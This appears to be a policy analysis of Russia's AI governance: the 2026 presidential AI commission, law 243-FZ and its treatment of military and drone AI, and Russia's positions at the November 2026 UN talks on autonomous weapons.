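In November 2025 Putin called for a national headquarters to direct the spread of AI across regions and industries, complaining that the existing working groups lacked the administrative power to do it. On 26 February 2026 he signed Decree 116, which created a Commission on the Development of AI Technologies under the president. The commission's members, according to CSIS, include senior economic officials, representatives of technology companies such as Yandex, the defence minister, and the director of the Federal Security Service (FSB), Russia's main domestic security agency.

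The commission's tasks are to secure Russian language models, computing centres, electronic components and enough electricity to run them, and to set directions for AI law. Civilian organisations and the military both need these. CSIS concludes that security institutions and favoured companies will jointly oversee large AI projects, and that civilian development and military applications will be integrated under the president.

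The commission's membership shows that Putin wants the security services present when the state sets priorities for civilian AI, but their influence there is harder to judge. The defence minister could use his seat to claim computing capacity for military projects, or he could leave most of the commission's work to the economic officials. His seat gives him no control over Mintsifry's budget.

In April Putin held a separate Kremlin meeting on AI with technology companies and officials. He said AI is changing the economy, the social sphere and state governance, according to Business Magazine's *Russia to Unite State and Business Efforts for AI Development* (2026). The meeting focused mainly on speeding up the use of AI and building a stable technological base in Russia.

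### From the March draft to law 243-FZ

In February 2025 Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko said that Russia would not introduce a legislative framework for AI for at least two years. But on 18 March 2026 the digital development ministry, Mintsifry, published a broad draft law covering developers, businesses and users, with rules on risk, liability and transparency. The draft gave the security services a role in certifying AI systems and explicitly exempted defence and security uses. CSIS described this as a divided system, with strict civilian oversight and unconstrained military development.

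The law that parliament passed covers only large foundation models, whereas the earlier version covered the whole AI market, according to Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026). The drafters also dropped the concept of "trusted" models and the detailed rules on liability. *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the law firm Denuo, explains that a presidential council on civil law had criticised the original, partly for contradicting the Civil Code. Digital Policy Alert's *Bill on Supporting the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* records that deputies received the new bill on 25 June. They passed it on 8 July, and Putin signed it later that month. Most of the provisions now in force took effect on 1 September.

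The defence exemption also changed. According to the Moscow city news agency, the law allows other federal laws and presidential acts to set special rules for large foundation models used in national defence and state security. The same clause covers policing, road safety, efforts against terrorism and money laundering, emergencies, diplomacy and public administration.

The March draft would have exempted military AI from the law outright. Under 243-FZ, a large military model is covered unless another law or a presidential act sets different rules for it. Putin can issue such an act by himself, and presidential acts that contain state secrets need not be published. In practice, the military could end up with as much freedom as under the draft, and outsiders might never learn of it.

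Even without special treatment, a defence institute would have few duties under the law if it never applied for "sovereign" or "national" status for its models. The law's main duties (securing the model, setting rules for its operation and keeping technical documents) fall on developers of models with one of these statuses, and begin only in March 2027. For either status, the developer must be under Russian control, keep data in Russian-owned data centres inside the country and have the model checked against Russian law and "traditional" values. A sovereign model must be wholly the developer's own work, while a national one may use foreign open-source components, such as Qwen or DeepSeek.

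Under these definitions, a military application built on Qwen could qualify as national at best, which would not meet Putin's demand for sovereign AI in defence. An RBC source in the industry thought that Sberbank's model met the criteria for sovereign status and Yandex's met those for national status, according to Meduza's *Russia's State Duma passes law regulating AI* (2026). If Putin held the armed forces to the legal meaning of "sovereign", they might have very few language models to choose from.

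Russia has not yet settled where organisations must use Russian AI models. In late November 2026 the head of Mintsifry, Maksut Shadaev, said he expected at least two sovereign models and several national ones to be registered in spring 2027. His ministry wants to make them compulsory, with some exceptions, in education, health care, public administration and critical information infrastructure, according to SecurityLab's *Российский ИИ по обязанности* (2026). Large companies have objected that free foreign models are sometimes better. The civilian rule could reach the offices of arms makers even though defence is not one of the four areas, because Russian law counts the defence industry's information systems as critical infrastructure. Systems running by March 2027 would have until September 2032 to comply, provided they keep and process their data in Russia.

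The March draft may still be under consideration. Denuo treats it as the original version of the law, but in July Firm.One listed it among bills still in preparation. Both could be right if the government passed the less controversial part first and kept the rest for later. In that case, the outright exemption for defence could return. Firm.One also describes proposed amendments to the law on foreign investment in companies important to defence and state security. They would make developing, deploying or selling AI a strategic activity, which would bring much of the civilian AI industry under a law written to protect national defence. Foreign investors could then need government approval even for deals with companies that merely use AI in their products.

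### Would the law cover a drone's recognition software?

Take a small neural network that finds vehicles in a drone's video, as the V2U's software reportedly does. To count as a large foundation model, a program must meet all six criteria that Thotahewage and Tarasenko (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*, draw from the legal definition:

1. It performs intellectual tasks at least about as well as a person. A good network might recognise a tank as reliably as an operator does, so this is arguably met.
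2. It uses algorithms and has learned from datasets. The network has.
3. It recognises patterns, provides information, makes decisions or predicts outcomes for goals that a person has set. Recognising vehicles fits.
4. It serves as a basis for creating and refining various types of software. A network trained to find vehicles does not, even if engineers can retrain it for new targets.
5. It has at least one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns in training. This one has far fewer.
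6. People use it for a large number of different tasks. This one has a single task.

The exact size of the networks in Russian drones is not public, but ordinary object detectors are a good guide. The five sizes of YOLOv8, a widely used family of detectors, range from about 3 million to 68 million parameters, or roughly a three-hundredth to a fifteenth of the legal threshold.

The network fails three of the six criteria, and failing one would be enough to put it outside the law, with or without an exemption for defence. Denuo reaches the same conclusion for computer vision and specialised AI in general. A network of the same size used to look for forest fires from a civilian drone is also outside the law. The divided system that CSIS saw in the March draft therefore does not exist for this kind of software, because 243-FZ regulates neither its military nor its civilian use.

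This could change as drones carry larger models. A model with a billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a Jetson Orin. A general model on a drone might meet all six criteria if it could interpret images, follow written instructions and serve as a base for other programs. The clause on special rules for defence would affect the weapon itself only if the model met those criteria.

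## What does Russia want from the UN talks on autonomous weapons, and why?

Russian law places few limits on the software in the country's drones, and Russia also opposes new international limits. It wants states to keep discussing autonomous weapons under an existing UN treaty, rely on the humanitarian law they already have, and decide for themselves how people should control such weapons. In November 2026 most parties to that treaty wanted to start negotiating binding rules, but Russia refused, and the conference settled for something weaker.

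### The treaty and the expert group

The treaty is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework with five protocols on particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision, even one about a meeting's agenda.

After informal meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 states agreed on 11 guiding principles. One is that people must remain responsible for decisions to use a weapon because responsibility cannot pass to a machine, as Kommersant's *Машинальный ответ* (2026) reports.

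From 2024 to 2026 the GGE had to draft "elements of an instrument" without prejudging its nature, which left open whether the instrument would be binding. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, described this work to a preparatory meeting in September 2026, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*.

### A narrow definition

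In its submissions to the GGE, Russia has defined a lethal autonomous weapon as a fully autonomous unmanned device, other than ordnance, that carries out combat and support missions without any operator involvement. This excludes the Lancet, whose crew chooses the target. It might even exclude a V2U without a radio link, since a drone that blows itself up on its target is arguably ordnance. A treaty built on this definition might not cover many of the drones that worry other states.

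In a 2026 working paper on military AI, Russia also argues that it is too early to discuss prohibitions because states have not agreed on basic terms, including "AI" itself. This argument weakened somewhat that September, when the GGE agreed by consensus on a description of lethal autonomous weapons and Russia welcomed the group's report. States still have no agreed definition of AI, but they do not need one to regulate weapons that select their own targets.

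### Existing law and human control

Russia's main legal argument is that humanitarian law already applies in full. Commanders must distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions whatever weapon they use, and these duties fall on people, not machines. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires a state to check whether international law would prohibit a new weapon.

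Article 36 does not prescribe how to conduct these reviews, and states need not share the results. Russia considers this flexibility an advantage. But it also prevents outsiders from checking whether Russian lawyers reviewed the V2U, or what they concluded. At the September meeting, Austria's delegate warned that many different national interpretations could undermine the law.

Russia also argues that AI can help armies obey the law by analysing data faster, striking more accurately and reducing human error. In the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026), Gerald Mako of the Cambridge Central Asia Forum responds by citing civilian casualties in Ukraine. Short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 there in 2025, and civilian casualties from these drones were 120 per cent higher than in 2024. Human pilots steer most such drones, so the figures are weak evidence about the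 accuracy of autonomous targeting. They are stronger evidence against another Russian claim, that human control ensures compliance with humanitarian law. Mako gives the example of drones guided by fibre-optic cable, which Russian forces have used to hunt civilians even though the cable gives the pilot reliable control until impact.

Russia accepts that people must keep control of autonomous weapons, but it wants each state to choose how. Its working paper lists many possible methods:

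- making the system more reliable and tolerant of faults
- limiting the types of target, and the duration, area and scale of an operation
- testing the system in real operating conditions and letting only trained people use it
- being able to intervene in time and switch it off
- supervising its manufacture, dismantling and disposal.

Russia does not consider direct control by an operator essential. According to Mako, it has repeatedly rejected a shared standard such as "meaningful human control", which it regards as unrelated to existing law. The Molniya drone that exploded in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, for example, had a set destination and a list of target types, according to the investigators. Under Russia's approach, those limits might count as human control, even though nobody could have called the drone off.

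The working paper is inconsistent about reliability. Russia presents reliability as a benefit of AI and a means of human control, but objects to bringing "reliability, explainability and traceability" into the talks because it considers such concepts subjective. Russia also argues that ethics and human rights law are not sufficient grounds for restrictions.

Russia also wants states to keep control of their domestic rules, including those for private companies. This fits the March 2026 draft of its AI law, which exempts defence. Russia suggests that future talks cover a clear distinction between civilian and military AI, among other topics, though its own makers of dual-use drones would make that distinction hard to draw.

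### Why Russia wants to stay in the CCW

Russia says the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) is the best place to discuss autonomous weapons because the states developing them take part and the group balances humanitarian concerns against "legitimate defence interests". For military AI more broadly, it prefers the UN Disarmament Commission, which is open to every UN member and produces recommendations. It opposes a new UN working group, partly because of the cost, and calls the international summits on "responsible" military AI destructive.

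Russia's preference for the CCW does not prove that it wants to obstruct the talks, although the CCW's use of consensus gives Russia a veto. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office argues that consensus there has turned from an aspiration into a requirement that any state can exploit. But South Africa, which wanted negotiations on autonomous weapons, also warned against moving them elsewhere, and South Korea, Japan and India favoured the CCW too.

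States could write a treaty without Russia, as they did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Russia joined neither treaty. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could set a standard for its members and put some pressure on other states, but it would not bind Russia.

### Russia's record since 2017

Russia took its position long before the V2U appeared. In a working paper for the GGE's first session in November 2017, it complained that there were no working examples of lethal autonomous weapons to discuss. It also rejected preventive prohibitions and restrictions, which ruled out a moratorium as well as a ban.

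Since 2023 Russia has also opposed the UN General Assembly's yearly resolutions on autonomous weapons. It has no veto there, and it has lost heavily:

| Resolution | Adopted | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 | December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| 79/62 | December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| 80/57 | December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |

The United States voted for the 2023 resolution but joined Russia in opposing the one in 2025. None of the three resolutions is binding, but Russia dislikes that they gave the subject a place outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In October 2025, Konstantin Vorontsov, a Foreign Ministry arms control official, declared Russia's "unwavering commitment" to the CCW before a General Assembly committee (Vorontsov, 2025, *Statement by the Deputy Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*). Mako notes that in the same statement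 he called it "counterproductive" to move the discussion elsewhere.

The GGE's last session before the review conference ran from 31 August to 4 September 2026. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports that American and Russian opposition made diplomats doubt, on the final day, that the session would produce an agreement. The group adopted a report, but it was weaker than many states wanted. Austria's delegate complained that "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, but did not name them. Magnus Løvold, who writes the disarmament newsletter Spoiler Alert, blames the United States and Russia in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026).

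At the preparatory meeting a week later, Russia asked for a new GGE mandate that would keep the group as a forum for discussion. Austria replied that more deliberation would not settle the outstanding issues. Panama suggested that if the group were only going to repeat itself, it should meet for no more than five days.

Kommersant reported that in October Oleg Postnikov, head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, said Russia did not support "radically minded states" seeking an immediate ban. "An immediate ban" was a poor description of the main proposal put to the conference, which was to spend two years negotiating a protocol.

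### The review conference of November 2026

A dispute over observers threatened the conference before it opened. On 12 and 13 November, two annual meetings under existing CCW protocols ended without adopting their agendas. Russia would let them proceed only if observer organisations spoke in a single slot at the end of the day and avoided "politicised" remarks. It also wanted any state party to be able to stop the whole slot by complaining. Its main target was the European Union, an observer since 1995 that has often used its speaking time to condemn the war against Ukraine. Ireland called the conditions "a prospective veto", and the United States also objected, according to *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026).

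Russia blocked the review conference's agenda on 16 November, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). In remarks carried by RT the same day, Vorontsov said that Russia did not think the time had come for restrictions beyond existing law, and that it hoped for a "balanced" new mandate reflecting every party's position.

Delegates did discuss the substance that week. The chair had proposed a two-year mandate for a binding protocol, while the United States wanted five years of work on a non-binding agreement. Britain, Germany and France suggested negotiating a text and leaving its legal status open. Kommersant's *Reuters* (2026) relays these positions from diplomats who spoke to Reuters. A clear majority backed a binding protocol by 2028. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, called for one within a year, and about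 a dozen supported that deadline.

The text then grew weaker in stages, which Løvold describes as follows:

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law, with further rules "where appropriate" |
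| Friday night | A plain "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that would presumably be a protocol, then the same without that presumption |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 | "Elaborate" in place of "negotiate", and no mention of prohibitions and restrictions |

The conference ended at about five in the morning on 21 November with a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

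Much of this happened in closed sessions, and Løvold relies on unnamed delegates for what Russia did there. They reported that Russia objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" in the 2:00 draft. Delegates in the corridors also said that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. This is hearsay, and Løvold's publisher, Lex International, favours a treaty. But the objections match what Russian officials had said in public, and *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations.

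The United States shared Russia's opposition to a binding mandate, and Løvold says both countries gradually weakened the text. Russia made the last reported objections. In September the American delegation had asked for more meeting time, with subgroups for legal and technical questions, so it did want the work to continue.

Russian state media and the campaigners described the result differently. Sputnik reported in its headline that countries had agreed to draw up an agreement regulating lethal autonomous weapons within two years. It quoted the conference president as saying the work would establish which weapons humanitarian law prohibits and which ones states may regulate. The article mentioned disagreements and the campaigners' disappointment, but not Russia's objections. Nicole van Rooijen, director of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, said the delay put civilians at risk. Max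 Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which also campaigns for a treaty, called the outcome "an empty agreement".

Sputnik's headline overstates how firm the result is, since any state can still block the instrument or insist that it be non-binding. Calling the result "empty" is also a slight overstatement, because the previous mandate was only for elements of an instrument, whereas the new one is for the instrument itself. Løvold concludes that Russia and the United States got what they wanted. That is largely true of the legal question, although the United States had asked for five years and got two.

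### Explanations for Russia's position

One explanation is that Russia wants to be treated as a great power. Anna Nadibaidze, who studied Russia's CCW statements from 2014 to 2022, argued that its position reflects its wish for a multipolar world and for recognition as an equal in global affairs. This fits Russia's attachment to forums that can't act without its consent. This explanation is harder to test than the others, because a state that only wanted to avoid restrictions would also defend its veto.

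Russia's distrust of Western-led rules is easier to document because Russia states it openly. In its 2026 paper, Russia describes "responsible" military AI as a way for a group of leading countries to keep their freedom of action while holding back "undesirable" ones. Russia also opposes discriminatory export controls, an obvious concern for a country whose drones run on restricted American chips. The dispute over the EU shows the same distrust.

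But this distrust does not explain very well why Russia refused a CCW protocol. Brazil, Mexico, Panama and South Africa all wanted negotiations, while the United States opposed binding rules. Postnikov himself pointed out that Washington rejected restrictions too.

The simplest and best-supported explanation is that Russia wants to remain free to develop and use autonomous weapons. It expects military advantages from them and calls restrictions that impede "legitimate innovation" unacceptable. Like Russia, the United States and Israel have advanced weapons industries and consider existing law sufficient. Russia's opposition to new rules dates from at least 2017, so its drones in Ukraine cannot be the original reason for it, but they have given Russia more reason to maintain it. A rule that an operator must be able to call off an attack would forbid attack drones with no radio link, which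 Russia values because Ukraine cannot stop them by jamming.
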